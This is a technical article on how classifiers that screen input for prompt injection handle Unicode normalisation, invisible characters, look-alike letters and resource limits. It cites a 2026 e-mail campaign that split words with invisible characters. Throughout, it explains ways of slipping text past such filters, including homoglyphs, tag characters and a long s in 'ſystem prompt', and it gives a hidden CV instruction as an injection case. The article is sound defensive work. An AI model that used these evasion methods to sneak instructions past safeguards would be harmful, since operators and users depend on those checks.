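# Text normalisation and resource limits in classifiers that screen input to language models

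## What an input classifier does and why it can misread text

An input classifier is a program that reads text before a language model does and labels it safe or suspect. Developers put classifiers in front of chat assistants, e-mail assistants and agents that browse the web, mainly to catch prompt injection. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input so that the model follows it instead of its user or operator. The model that the classifier protects is called the guarded model.

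A classifier with sensible rules and good training can still fail. The text may be in a form that the classifier and the model it guards interpret differently, or it may take more time or memory to process than the classifier has. Both problems come from how computers store characters and how programs clean, split and compare them.

### Prompt injection

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C dates the term "prompt injection" to 2022. He attributes the problem to application developers' habit of joining their own instructions and other people's text into a single prompt, then treating the answer as if the model had kept the two apart. In his example, a recruiter's tool instructs the model to score a CV against a job's requirements, and the candidate has hidden an instruction in the CV to approve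 the application. The model has no built-in way to separate the tool's instruction from the candidate's. It predicts the next token (a unit of text, often part of a word) from everything before it.

His title makes a comparison with an older attack on databases, which engineers can prevent by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database engine can never run the data as a command. David C doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent defence. On his account, detection makes a successful attack less likely but leaves some risk for the rest of the system to handle, which is a modest but fair standard for an input classifier.

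The attacker need not be the user. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) use the term indirect prompt injection for attacks in which the application brings instructions into the prompt from outside content, such as a web page, an e-mail, a code repository or the result of a tool call. They distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to break its safety policies; a jailbreak can be one goal of an injection, as can stealing data or misusing a tool. Browser agents are especially exposed because they routinely read pages written by strangers. *BrowseSafe* (2025), a paper on such agents, describes injected text meant to make an agent ignore its developer's instructions or take unauthorised actions.

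It is unclear how common prompt injection is in practice. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranked it first in its August 2026 list of risks for language-model applications, for the third year in a row, but the number of recorded incidents remains relatively low, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The magazine's definition is wider than the one above because it includes a legitimate user's input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, so it would cover accidents.

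### Where the classifier stands

Text that the operator did not write, such as user messages, web pages, e-mails and tool results, counts as untrusted. The classifier checks this text before it reaches the guarded model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says on its help page for Claude's browser extension that it scans all untrusted content entering the model's context and flags possible injections before they can affect behaviour. A flag need not lead to a refusal. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, when Claude operates a computer through screenshots, additional classifiers look for injections in the images and steer the model to ask the user for confirmation before it acts.

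Input classifiers come in two broad kinds. A pattern matcher compares the text with a list of strings or regular expressions, which are short formulas that each describe a set of strings. For example, `fund(s|ing)?` matches "fund", "funds" and "funding". A pattern matcher is usually quick, and anyone can see afterwards which rule fired, but it misses anything its list doesn't cover. David C warns against relying on blocked phrases because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, many of which the model will understand.

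A learned classifier is a model that developers train on examples of safe and suspect text. It gives each passage a score, and the operator chooses the score above which a passage counts as suspect. It can recognise phrasings that no one wrote down in advance, but it needs more computation than a pattern matcher and its decisions are hard to explain. The pattern matcher compares stored characters, while the learned classifier works on tokens, and a change that a reader would not notice can alter both the characters and the tokens.

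### Bytes, code points and tokens

Computers store and send text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. Unicode, the standard catalogue of the world's characters, gives each character a number called a code point, written as U+ followed by hexadecimal digits. Latin a is U+0061 and é is U+00E9. UTF-8 is the usual rule for turning code points into bytes. It uses one byte for a, two for é, three for the euro sign and four for most emoji. The word "café", with é as a single code point, therefore has four code points and five bytes.

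A program reads those five bytes as "café" only if it applies the right rule. Under an older convention, in which each byte stands for one character, the same bytes become "cafÃ©". Even without an attack, a filter that looks for "café" but decodes the bytes this way will miss the word, while a model behind it that decodes them correctly will read it normally.

Language models process text as tokens. A tokenizer might keep "funding" whole but split "unfunded" into "un", "fund" and "ed". Different models use different tokenizers, so a learned classifier and the model it guards can split the same string into different tokens.

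### How cost grows

A stage that runs quickly on a short message may be slow on a long one, depending on how the number of steps grows with the length of the text. Counting the characters in a string takes one step per character, so doubling the text doubles the work. This is linear growth. Comparing every character with every character is quadratic, so doubling the text quadruples the work. Growth is exponential when a program tries every way of cutting a string into consecutive pieces. The string "abc" allows four cuttings (abc, a-bc, ab-c, a-b-c), and each further character doubles the number.

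| Length of text | Count each character (linear) | Compare each with each (quadratic) | Try every cutting (exponential) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 characters | 10 steps | 100 steps | 512 steps |
| 20 characters | 20 steps | 400 steps | 524,288 steps |
| 40 characters | 40 steps | 1,600 steps | 549,755,813,888 steps |

On a machine that performs a hundred million steps a second, the last entry in the table takes about an hour and a half, and adding ten characters increases that to about two months. The quadratic counts in the table are small because the strings are so short. A web page of 100,000 characters requires ten billion steps at the quadratic rate, which takes the same machine 100 seconds, compared with a thousandth of a second at the linear rate. Both quadratic and exponential growth occur in real classifiers. The standard form of attention, the operation by which most modern language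 models relate tokens to one another, compares every token in a passage with every other, and certain badly written patterns make a matcher do exponential work on repetitive input.

### Two requirements

An input classifier must judge the same content that the guarded model will read, but the two need not receive identical strings. A classifier may convert text to lowercase before comparing words, since "Funding" and "funding" are the same word for its purpose. The classifier misreads the text when its copy omits or splits up something that the guarded model can read.

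An input classifier must limit the resources it uses on every input. The limit must hold in the worst case, not just on average, because whoever writes the text can search for the worst case. Even if processing time grows only linearly with the length of the text, it will exceed any fixed limit if the text can be any length. Each stage therefore needs a budget, which is a fixed limit on the bytes, tokens, steps, time or memory that one input may use there. Security practitioners already treat excessive resource use as a standard risk. SC Media lists "unbounded consumption" among the ten categories of OWASP's 2026 edition, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang count floods of prompts, exhaustion through very long inputs and attacks that run up the victim's bill as threats to availability. These risks apply to the whole application, including the classifier, which handles the text first.

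The two requirements conflict. The easiest way to limit the resources used on a long document is to classify only its beginning, but then the classifier and the guarded model receive different text, unless the operator cuts the model's copy at the same place.

### The stages in order

A classifier built to meet both requirements can work in seven stages.

1. **Decode.** The program turns bytes into code points and rejects or replaces byte sequences that UTF-8 does not allow.
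2. **Check size.** It counts the code points and compares the number with the budget. A server will normally have capped the bytes already, so that decoding cannot run on without end.
3. **Normalise.** It rewrites different spellings of the same content as one string. A common tool is NFKC, the Unicode form that replaces stylistic variants by plain characters and then recombines letters with their accents. Invisible characters, code points that normally display nothing, need separate treatment at this stage.
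4. **Match patterns.** It runs the list of strings and regular expressions over the cleaned text.
5. **Tokenise.** It cuts the cleaned text into the tokens that the learned classifier expects.
6. **Run the learned classifier.** The model scores the text, in several portions if the text is longer than its window, the stretch of tokens it can read at once.
7. **Decide.** The program combines the results and lets the text through, blocks it or asks the user. It also needs a rule for the case where an earlier stage ran out of budget and gave no answer. To let the text through then is to fail open, and to block it is to fail closed.

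The size check comes early because the computation needed for every later step depends on the input's length. Normalisation has to come before both kinds of detection. A pattern is a fixed string or formula, so it will not match a word with a stray character inside it, and a tokenizer splits the text with any stray characters still in it. Pattern matching comes before the learned classifier mostly to save computation, since a match can settle a case before the classifier runs.

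### The e-mail campaign of 2026

Careless designs leave out the third stage, and a case from ordinary e-mail shows the result. In September, Microsoft (2026) described a phishing campaign whose senders had put invisible characters inside financial words such as "funding". The characters came from the Unicode block of tag characters, which are invisible copies of the basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation. Security researchers knew that these characters could hide instructions for language models, and Microsoft's team had built a search to find such prompt injection in e-mail. When the team looked at a sample of the flagged messages, it found no hidden instructions.

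The word still looked like "funding" to the recipient, but an extra character between its letters had changed it in storage from seven code points and seven bytes to eight code points and eleven bytes. A filter searching for the literal word would not find it. Learned classifiers have a similar problem. Microsoft explains that a tokenizer that would have produced a familiar unit may instead produce "fun", an unexpected character and "ding". If normalisation runs first, it removes the extra character, and both kinds of detector receive the plain word.

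The search matched roughly 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. In the first, most intense phase, weekday counts ranged from 1 million to 2.37 million, with the peak on 26 February. TNW's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word* applies that range to the full three months of heavy use. It also points out that Microsoft gives another peak, of over 2.3 million on 11 February, but that figure comes from a chart covering only the week before and the week after the start, which excludes 26 February. Microsoft reports that weekday counts had fallen by about 80% by late March.

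Finance-themed sender domains accounted for about 96% of the messages that the search flagged. Microsoft counted 148 of these domains on 9 February alone and hundreds over the whole period. The mail went out through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing platform, which told Microsoft that its moderation reaches the same verdict on a message with or without invisible characters. That may well be true, but it would mean only that the characters made no difference to the platform's moderation, since the platform relayed the campaign.

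Protections that did not depend on the tag characters flagged over 99% of the messages. They included checks on the reputation of senders, network addresses and links, authentication checks, and learned spam models. Defender, Microsoft's mail filter, can also take a picture of a message and read the visible text from it. TNW concludes that the evasion failed, which seems right for Microsoft's own customers. However, the figure comes from Microsoft and covers the layers together, so it does not show how a keyword filter would have done alone. Other mail systems may have fared differently, and Microsoft advises defenders to test their own. An input classifier in front of a language model often has less evidence than a mail filter, because a paragraph from a web page or a tool result may arrive with no sender history, and the classifier must then rely mostly on the text.

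Guard models have the same weakness more generally. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang report that changing a text's script, formatting or word boundaries can get it past them without changing its meaning.

Microsoft's advice to "normalize before you match" means stripping or folding invisible characters in an email's subject and body before any keyword, signature or regular expression runs. It recommends the same step before an AI assistant takes in the mail, which serves the first requirement because the classifier and the guarded model can then work from one cleaned string. Tag characters are so rare in ordinary mail that their presence is a strong warning, so a careful program records what it found before it deletes anything. Normalisation also needs exceptions, because stripping every tag character would turn the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales into the same plain black flag. Unicode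 builds each of them from a black flag and a run of tag characters, which is why the first version of Microsoft's search kept flagging harmless messages.

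## Unicode normalisation forms step by step

The word "café" in the earlier example had four code points because its é was the single code point U+00E9. Another program may store the é as a plain e followed by U+0301, the combining acute accent, which attaches to the letter before it. The word then has five code points and six bytes. The two versions look the same to a reader, but a pattern matcher searching for the first will miss the second. Unicode normalisation removes such differences, and it makes up much of a classifier's third stage.

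### Why one character has several spellings

Most of the duplicates come from older character sets. Before Unicode, manufacturers and national standards bodies had their own sets, many of which included ready-made accented letters. Unicode kept these letters as single code points so that software could convert old text to Unicode and back without loss. It also has combining marks, which can go on any letter, even in combinations that no older set contained. A ready-made accented letter can therefore usually be written in at least two ways, as a single code point or as a base letter followed by combining marks.

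Some letters can be encoded in three ways. Å can be U+00C5, the letter of the Scandinavian alphabets; U+0041 followed by U+030A, a plain A with a combining ring; or U+212B, the sign for the ångström, a unit of length. In *Unicode Normalization Forms* (Unicode Standard Annex 15), the main guide to normalisation, Whistler (2026) attributes extra signs like this last one to compatibility with earlier encodings. Korean has many more duplicates, since Unicode contains 11,172 ready-made syllables as well as the consonants and vowels that make them up.

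Web formats do not require authors to normalise their text, according to W3C's *Character Model for the World Wide Web*. A browser agent can therefore encounter any of these spellings.

### Canonical and compatibility equivalence

Two strings are canonically equivalent if they represent the same characters and should always look and behave the same when software displays them correctly. The three spellings of Å are canonically equivalent, and so are the two spellings of é.

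Compatibility equivalence is looser and also covers strings that represent the same underlying characters but may look or behave differently, such as the superscript ⁵ and the ordinary 5. The ligature ﬁ (U+FB01), a single code point for a joined f and i, is likewise compatibility equivalent to the two separate letters.

The Unicode Character Database, a set of data files that accompanies the standard, lists the decomposition mappings of all characters that have them except Korean syllables, which a program can decompose by arithmetic. The mapping of é to e and an accent is canonical, while the mapping of ﬁ to f and i is a compatibility mapping. The Unicode Consortium's *Conformance*, a chapter of the standard, defines two strings as canonically equivalent if they become identical once a program has applied every canonical mapping and put accents and other combining marks in a fixed order.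 The test for compatibility equivalence is the same except that the program applies both kinds of mapping.

### The four forms

The normalisation forms differ in which mappings they use and in whether they recombine letters and accents at the end. In their names, D stands for decomposition and C for composition. Compatibility is K because C was already taken. The table shows what each form does to "ﬁancé２", a string of six code points that begins with the ligature and ends with a full-width 2 (U+FF12), a wide version of the digit used in East Asian text.

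| Form | Mappings | Recombines accents | Result for "ﬁancé２" | Code points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFD | canonical | no | ﬁ, a, n, c, e, accent, ２ | 7 |
| NFC | canonical | yes | ﬁ, a, n, c, é, ２ | 6 |
| NFKD | canonical and compatibility | no | f, i, a, n, c, e, accent, 2 | 8 |
| NFKC | canonical and compatibility | yes | f, i, a, n, c, é, 2 | 7 |

A search for "fiancé" can succeed only in the last two rows, and only if the search word is in the same form as the text. The operator therefore needs to normalise the list of patterns as well as the input.

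### The algorithm

The Vietnamese letter ệ has a circumflex above and a dot below. A text can store it as ê (U+00EA) followed by a combining dot below (U+0323).

The program first decomposes the string by replacing each character that has a mapping with that mapping. It repeats this on the result, because a mapping may contain characters that also have mappings. Here ê becomes e and a combining circumflex, and the dot has no mapping, so the string is now U+0065 U+0302 U+0323. The ready-made ệ (U+1EC7) would have taken two rounds, first becoming ẹ (U+1EB9) and a circumflex, then e, a dot and a circumflex (U+0065 U+0323 U+0302).

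Those two results contain the same marks in different orders, so the program next sorts the marks. Every code point has a combining class, a number from 0 to 254. Letters and most other characters have class 0, and Unicode calls any character of that class a starter. Ordinary marks have class 220 if they go below the letter and 230 if they go above it. Whenever a mark is directly followed by one with a lower, nonzero class, the program swaps the two, repeating until no such pair is left. The circumflex (230) and the dot (220) therefore change places. Marks of equal class stay in their original order because the order of two marks on the same side determines which one sits closer to the letter. Sorting is the last step in NFD and NFKD.

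For NFC and NFKC, the program then recombines what it can. Starting from the second code point, it pairs each one with the nearest starter before it and checks whether Unicode has a single character for that pair. If so, the program replaces the starter with that character and deletes the mark. So e and the dot become ẹ, then ẹ and the circumflex become ệ. All five possible spellings of ệ end up as U+1EC7. A pair cannot combine if there is another starter between its two members, or if a mark between them has a class equal to or higher than that of the mark being attached.

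The next table follows both examples through to NFKC.

| Step | ê with dot below | ﬁancé２ |
|---|---|---|
| Input | U+00EA U+0323 | U+FB01 U+0061 U+006E U+0063 U+00E9 U+FF12 |
| Decompose | U+0065 U+0302 U+0323 | U+0066 U+0069 U+0061 U+006E U+0063 U+0065 U+0301 U+0032 |
| Order the marks | U+0065 U+0323 U+0302 | no change |
| Recombine | U+1EC7 | U+0066 U+0069 U+0061 U+006E U+0063 U+00E9 U+0032 |

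Recombination does not rejoin the f and the i into a ligature, because it uses only canonical equivalents. Unicode also excludes certain letters of Indian scripts, Tibetan and Hebrew from recombination, so their parts stay separate. Recombination never restores a character that maps to a single other character. For example, NFC turns the ångström sign into the letter Å (U+00C5).

NFC text can still contain combining marks. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of ḋ (U+1E0B) followed by a combining dot below. Decomposition and sorting put the lower dot first, and recombination then produces ḍ (U+1E0D) followed by a combining dot above. The second dot stays separate because Unicode has no single code point for a d with both dots. Many scripts depend on combining marks, so a classifier should not treat a leftover mark as a sign of tampering.

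Most text needs little of this work. ASCII, the 128 characters that cover plain English, is the same in all four forms. For other text, the database lists a value of yes, no or maybe for each code point in each form, and a program can usually use these values to check in a single pass whether a string is already normalised. Normalising a string again in the same form changes nothing. But if one program in a chain applies NFKC or NFKD, later normalisation cannot restore the distinctions it removed.

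### What NFKC folds and what it leaves

NFKC suits classifiers because it removes many stylistic variants that a person, and often a language model, can still read as ordinary text.

| Class | Example | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| Full-width forms | ２ (U+FF12) | 2 |
| Ligatures | ﬃ (U+FB03) | ffi |
| Mathematical letters | 𝐟 (U+1D41F) | f |
| Superscripts | ⁵ (U+2075) | 5 |
| Circled digits | ① (U+2460) | 1 |
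| Roman numeral characters | Ⅳ (U+2163) | IV |
| Squared abbreviations | ㎒ (U+3392) | MHz |
| No-break space | U+00A0 | ordinary space |

Normalisation does not change capitals to lower case or remove accents. The Cyrillic а (U+0430) also remains distinct from the Latin a, because Unicode treats them as different letters despite their similar appearance. A program needs a separate table of confusables to connect them. Characters with the same function can also remain distinct. W3C gives the example of the Chinese and Japanese full stop (U+3002), which does not become an ordinary full stop. Some stylistic variants have no compatibility mapping for historical reasons, and Unicode's stability rules now forbid adding one.

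Most invisible characters also survive normalisation. The tag characters that split the word "funding" in the 2026 phishing campaign have no decomposition mapping, so all four forms would have left the word split. A developer who took "normalise before you match" to mean calling the library's NFKC function would have missed the whole campaign.

### Case folding

Case folding maps letters to a common case so that "Ignore" and "IGNORE" compare as equal. For most letters it gives the same result as conversion to lowercase, but it is meant for comparing text, not displaying it, and some results differ. The German ß folds to ss, so "heiß" and "heiss" match. Cherokee letters fold to capitals because Unicode added the small ones later and had already promised to keep existing foldings stable. A variant called simple case folding always maps one code point to one code point, for programs that cannot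 let a string grow, but W3C considers it unsuitable for the web.

Default case folding does not suit every language. Turkish has a dotted and a dotless i, each with its own capital, and W3C mentions the city of Diyarbakır, whose name contains both. In capitals the name is DİYARBAKIR. Default folding turns the I into a dotted i and the İ into an i with a separate combining dot, so the result does not match the folded form of "Diyarbakır". A Turkish pattern list needs Turkish folding rules or both versions of such words.

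Case folding and normalisation also affect each other. Folding leaves the squared abbreviation ㎒ unchanged because it has no lowercase form, but NFKC then turns it into "MHz", which contains two capitals. Folding can also undo normalisation, because its result may contain a letter and a mark that ought to combine. For a reliable comparison that ignores both case and compatibility differences, a program has to fold and normalise twice. The Unicode Consortium's full procedure also begins with NFD, because of 63 Greek letters with a small iota underneath. Folding turns that iota into a full letter, and an accent that follows can then end up on the iota instead of the letter it belongs to.

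The combined mapping NFKC_Casefold does most of this in one pass. Its data file lists the result of repeated folding and compatibility decomposition for each character, so a program only has to replace each character with its entry and put the whole string in NFC. The mapping also deletes default-ignorable code points, which software normally does not display, such as tag characters and zero-width spaces. It would therefore have turned the split "Funding" back into "funding".

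The Consortium designed this mapping for comparing identifiers, such as user names or the names of variables in a program, and it can remove distinctions that matter in prose. For example, it deletes the zero-width non-joiner, an invisible character that Persian spelling needs. W3C explains that this character is the only difference between the Persian words for "alone" and "bodies". The mapping is still useful for finding forbidden phrases, where occasionally merging two words does little harm, but its output cannot replace the original text.

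### Text that arrives in pieces

Joining two normalised strings can produce a string that is not normalised. Suppose a classifier receives a web page in chunks, and one chunk ends with "cafe" and the next begins with U+0301, the combining acute accent. Both chunks are in NFC, since neither contains a sequence that can be composed. When joined, they contain the five-code-point spelling of "café", and a pattern with the four-code-point spelling will not match it. The same can happen in NFD, where a mark at the start of the second string may belong before a mark at the end of the first.

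Any part of a normalised string is itself normalised, so a classifier that has the whole text should normalise it before dividing it into portions. The portions need to overlap, because a cut may still separate a letter from its accent or split a word.

A classifier that must start before the text is complete can hold back the end of each chunk. Whistler describes a method that uses the quick check values to find the last code point in the chunk that never combines with anything before it. The program processes everything before that code point and keeps the rest until more text arrives. In the example, it would keep the final "e" and attach the accent when the next chunk arrived. The kept text is normally very short, although a long run of combining marks can make it longer.

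An application may also join strings after the classifier has finished. For example, it may normalise its own instructions and a retrieved document separately, then put them in one prompt. If the document begins with a combining mark, the mark attaches to the last character of the instructions, and the guarded model receives a character that was in neither string. At most a few characters around the join can change, so this is a small risk by itself. The application can remove the risk by normalising the finished prompt, or by starting each document with a line break, which does not combine with a mark.

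Optimisations in a library can also cause errors. Unicode 16 added characters in three scripts (Kirat Rai, Tulu-Tigalari and Gurung Khema) that are correct in NFC on their own but change after certain other characters. A library that checks only adjacent characters may stop too early and return the wrong string. Whistler advises developers to check optimised code against Unicode's official test file.

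### Changes between Unicode versions

Unicode adds characters nearly every year, so an operator needs to know whether upgrading a library will change how text is normalised. Since version 4.1, Unicode has guaranteed that a string normalises to the same result in any two versions, if both versions contain all its characters. It does this by fixing the set of permitted recombinations at version 3.1. Whistler gives the hypothetical example of a new ready-made letter for Q with a caron, the small v-shaped accent. NFC would still write Q and the caron separately, because combining them would change the normalised form of older text. The Unicode Consortium's list of corrected decompositions has only six entries, all for rare Chinese characters.

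The guarantee does not cover characters that are missing from the library's version of Unicode. An older library treats an unknown code point as a starter with no mapping and passes it through unchanged. If the code point is a new combining mark, the library will not sort it, and if it is a stylistic variant of a known letter, the library will not replace it. A newer library elsewhere in the application may sort or replace the character, and the classifier and the guarded model can then receive different strings.

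Such gaps occur after every release. Unicode 18 came out on 16 September 2026 with 13,007 new characters (Unicode Consortium, 2026, *Announcing the Unicode Standard, Version 18.0*). ICU, a library that many companies use to handle the world's languages, added them on 27 October, almost six weeks later, and each application then had to install the new version. The effect is probably small this time, since 11,328 of the new characters belong to the historical Chinese Seal script.

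Whistler's annex offers a stricter procedure that guarantees normalised text will stay the same in every later version of Unicode. A program normalises as usual but stops with an error if it finds an unassigned character. A classifier that blocked text on every such error would also reject legitimate text. For example, Unicode 18 includes a sign for the UAE dirham, and a library still on version 17 would return an error for any price list that used it. For general text, flagging the unknown character and continuing seems more sensible.

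The Unicode 18 edition of the annex does not change these rules. The draft release notes, *Unicode 18.0.0* (Unicode Consortium, 2026), list no significant changes to the annex. The four forms, the stability policy and the advice on NFKC are worded as they were in the Unicode 17 edition, *Unicode Normalization Forms* (Whistler, 2025).

### Lost meaning, and why the classifier needs a copy

That advice includes a warning that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". Some of the distinctions they remove carry meaning. For example, NFKC turns 2⁵, which equals 32, into 25. W3C gives the example of 8½, which becomes 81/2. W3C calls the result an ASCII string, but its slash is the fraction slash (U+2044), which a pattern with an ordinary slash will not match. NFKC also merges bold and plain letters, which may be different variables in mathematics. Whistler compares the compatibility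 forms to converting text to uppercase or lowercase, which helps a program identify the core of a text but should not always be used to change the text itself.

A classifier can avoid this damage by normalising a copy of the text and basing its decision on that copy, while the guarded model receives the original or an NFC version of it. This agrees with the rules in the Unicode Consortium's chapter on conformance. A program that is claimed to preserve the meaning of a text may replace characters only with canonical equivalents, which permits NFC but not NFKC. The rules also allow a program to transform text internally if the result never becomes visible outside it, as with a classifier's private copy.

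Microsoft advises removing invisible characters from e-mail before an AI assistant reads it. Applying NFKC at that stage too would give an assistant that checks invoices or homework the wrong numbers, such as 106 for 10⁶. The same error usually matters little in the classifier's copy, because changing a nearby exponent doesn't alter an instruction to ignore the operator. A pattern that looks for long numbers might raise a false alarm over the changed number, but the user's document stays intact.

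The normalised copy can differ in length from the original, so the hundredth character of one may be the ninety-seventh of the other. If the classifier is to point to a suspect passage or remove it, the program has to record which part of the original each part of the copy came from. Pattern matchers and learned classifiers may also need different copies. A pattern matcher can work on text normalised with NFKC_Casefold, while a learned classifier should receive text in the form its developers used for training.

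## Look-alike letters and invisible characters

NFKC does not merge look-alike letters from different scripts, and it leaves most invisible characters in place. Unicode Technical Standard 39, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), is the main guide to both problems. It deals with identifiers, which are short strings, such as user names and domain names, that people need to tell apart by eye. An input classifier mostly handles prose, where some of the standard's methods work badly unless the operator adapts them.

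### Skeletons

Confusables are characters that look alike but have different code points, such as the Latin a and the Cyrillic а. The standard includes a table that maps each one to a prototype, which is one or more characters representing everything with that shape. The prototype of the Cyrillic а is the Latin a, and the prototype of œ is the two letters oe. The Unicode 16 edition of the table had about 6,565 entries, according to the developer paultendo in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*.

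Replacing every character with its prototype produces a skeleton, and two strings are confusable if they have the same skeleton. In version 18.0.0, published in August 2026, a program computes it in this order:

1. Put the characters in the order in which a screen would show them in a left-to-right paragraph.
2. Move each combining mark back behind its letter.
3. Replace characters that the screen would mirror. In right-to-left text a stored "<" appears as ">", so the program writes ">".
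4. Convert the string to NFD, which separates letters from their accents.
5. Delete default-ignorable code points, which covers nearly all invisible characters.
6. Replace each remaining character with its prototype. A character without an entry stays as it is.
7. Convert the result to NFD again, because the earlier steps may have left accents in the wrong order.

The first three steps reproduce what a person sees, and the Consortium lets a program skip them if the text has no right-to-left letters. A classifier can normally skip them for Hebrew and Arabic too, because the guarded model receives characters in stored order, not displayed order, unless it reads screenshots. The remaining four steps turn "pаypаl", written with two Cyrillic letters, into a string that matches the skeleton of the real name.

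The mappings can change with each version, so an operator who stores the skeletons of a pattern list has to recompute them after an upgrade. Libraries can also differ from the standard. The formula in docs.rs' *Module confusable*, the documentation of a Rust library, includes the table and both conversions to NFD but not the deletion of invisible characters. If a program followed it exactly, "funding" with a tag character inserted would have a different skeleton from the plain word.

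### "Modem" and "modern"

The table maps the letter m to rn, since the two look alike in many fonts. "Modem" therefore becomes "rnodern", and so does "modern", which already ends in rn. A program that compares skeletons can't tell these ordinary English words apart.

(In a later post, paultendo, in *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*, lists rn and m among the pairs that the table does not cover. That is a mistake, because one character may have a sequence as its prototype.)

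As with normalisation, the patterns need the same treatment as the text. The skeleton of "system prompt" is "systern prornpt", so a matcher that searches skeleton text for the plain phrase will never find it, even if nobody has disguised it. A list of fixed phrases is easy to convert. Regular expressions need more care because the table also changes some of their symbols. The vertical bar, which separates alternatives, becomes an l, so the earlier pattern `fund(s|ing)?` would turn into `fund(sling)?`. Someone has to rewrite such patterns by hand, or the program has to transform only their literal letters.

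The table also maps the capital I to a lower-case l, so "Ignore" becomes "lgnore" while "ignore" does not change. Case folding before computing the skeleton would make the two agree, but it would miss some look-alikes. The Cyrillic В looks like a Latin B, but its lower-case form в does not look like b. The chat server Ergo, which uses skeletons to stop people from imitating one another's nicknames, therefore computes the skeleton first and folds case afterwards, according to paultendo's *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two*. A classifier that does the same needs two versions of the pattern, "ignore" and "lgnore".

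The other difficulty is false matches in prose. A rule against the insult "bum" would also match "burn", and a rule for the English word "cop" would match the Russian сор, which means litter. The Consortium acknowledges that its test may be "overly inclusive". If one character resembles a second and the second resembles a third, the table treats all three as alike, even if nobody would confuse the first with the third. Measuring how similar two shapes are would be more exact, but the Consortium decided against it because it would need much more computation and better data.

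That is a reasonable choice for user names, because a person whose name collides with another can pick a new one, and each sign-up involves a single short string. A classifier may check thousands of words in a document, and any false match could block the whole document. Even Ergo, which only handles nicknames, removed the mapping from m to rn to reduce false alarms, and a classifier for prose has more reason to do so. The Consortium also says that programs should not use skeletons to normalise identifiers, so a skeleton should be used only in the classifier's private copy.

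The table also has gaps. In *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*, paultendo used a program to compare images of characters and found 793 close pairs that the table lacks. This is one developer's measurement, and the number depends on the fonts and the threshold he chose. The Consortium notes that the table can't link different sequences that look the same, such as two spellings of the Tamil word shri.

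Accents need separate treatment because the skeleton keeps them. The standard suggests treating a string as suspect if it contains the same mark twice in a row, more than four marks in a row, or a mark that can't be seen on its letter, such as a second dot on an i. A matcher for English can also delete combining marks after Latin letters from its own copy of the text, though "résumé" and "resume" then become the same word.

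### Mixed scripts

A program can also look for disguised words without a table of look-alikes, by checking whether a word combines letters from different scripts. Unicode lists the scripts that use each character, and a string is mixed-script if its characters have no script in common. Digits and punctuation count as belonging to every script. Japanese, which combines Chinese characters with two syllabaries, counts as a single writing system. The examples in the table come from the standard.

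| String | Characters | Scripts in common | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | all Latin | Latin | single-script |
| Сirсlе | three Cyrillic, three Latin | none | mixed-script |
| СігсӀе | all Cyrillic | Cyrillic | single-script |
| Circ1e | Latin with the digit 1 | Latin | single-script |
| ねガ | one from each Japanese syllabary | Japanese | single-script |

The all-Cyrillic word and the one with the digit both pass a script check, although their skeletons match that of "Circle". A script check therefore can't replace skeletons, but it avoids the worst false alarms that skeletons produce, since "modem" and "сор" each contain only one script.

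Flagging mixed-script text also produces false alarms. A Russian review of a phone usually gives the maker's name in Latin letters, so it mixes scripts. The Unicode Consortium defines several levels of strictness for identifiers, and the stricter ones allow Latin alongside Japanese, Chinese or Korean. The next level allows Latin with one other widely used script, but not with Cyrillic or Greek. The Russian review would pass only at the level that accepts any mixture of scripts.

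Checking each word separately removes most of these alarms. But some words legitimately mix scripts, such as the Russian "PDF-файл" (PDF file), "β-carotene" and the standard's example "Toys-Я-Us". Splitting words at hyphens would prevent false alarms on all three.

A mixed-script check finds more if it runs after NFKC, because mathematical letters count as belonging to every script until NFKC turns them into plain Latin ones. But NFKC also turns the micro sign in "µm" (micrometre) into the Greek letter mu, which makes the abbreviation a mixed-script word, so a program that checks after NFKC needs an exception for units.

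A mixed-script word is weak evidence by itself. The evidence is much stronger if the word's skeleton also matches a pattern on the operator's list, because the two rarely coincide by accident. Words made entirely of Cyrillic look-alikes would still get past this rule, so the program should also compare a word's script with that of its neighbours. The Consortium gives a similar example for domain names. An all-Cyrillic "сігсӀе" is normal before the Russian ending .рф, but may warrant a browser warning before .com.

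### Where the table and NFKC disagree

NFKC and the confusables table give different results for some characters. For example, NFKC turns the long s (ſ) into s because it is an old form of that letter, while the table turns it into f because it looks like an f. paultendo found 31 such conflicts. The other 30 are 16 styled versions of the capital I, seven styled zeros and seven styled ones. NFKC followed by conversion to lower case turns a bold mathematical I into i, for instance, while the table turns it into l.

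Those 30 conflicts don't change the result if a program runs NFKC and then applies the whole table, without folding case in between. The table also maps the plain I and the plain 1 to l, and the plain 0 to a capital O, so the 30 characters get the same skeleton as they would from the table alone. Only the long s comes out differently.

paultendo first argued that programs should run NFKC before the table and drop the entries that NFKC makes unnecessary. About 613 entries then remain, including eight that he added himself. In his follow-up post, paultendo withdrew the claim that the 31 entries were wrong. The standard prescribes NFD, which leaves the long s alone, and the table then correctly describes how the letter looks. In a survey of twelve systems, one of them the standard's own algorithm, he found none that passed text through NFKC on its way to the table.

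The standard's order suits user names, because the aim there is to predict what a person will see. An input classifier has to predict how the guarded model will process the text, and in nearly all text that contains a long s, the letter stands for s. If NFKC is applied first, a pattern for "system prompt" matches "ſystem prompt". Under the standard's order, the first word begins with f and the pattern doesn't match. Applying NFKC first also helps because the table alone may miss some stylistic variants that NFKC would replace. The Consortium's volunteers concentrated on characters that identifiers may contain, and stylistic variants were not a primary focus.

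A classifier that applies NFKC before mapping look-alike letters will miss a long s (ſ) used in place of f, because NFKC converts it to an ordinary s. An operator could catch this by running the two steps in both orders and matching against each result, but that would roughly double the matching work to handle one character.

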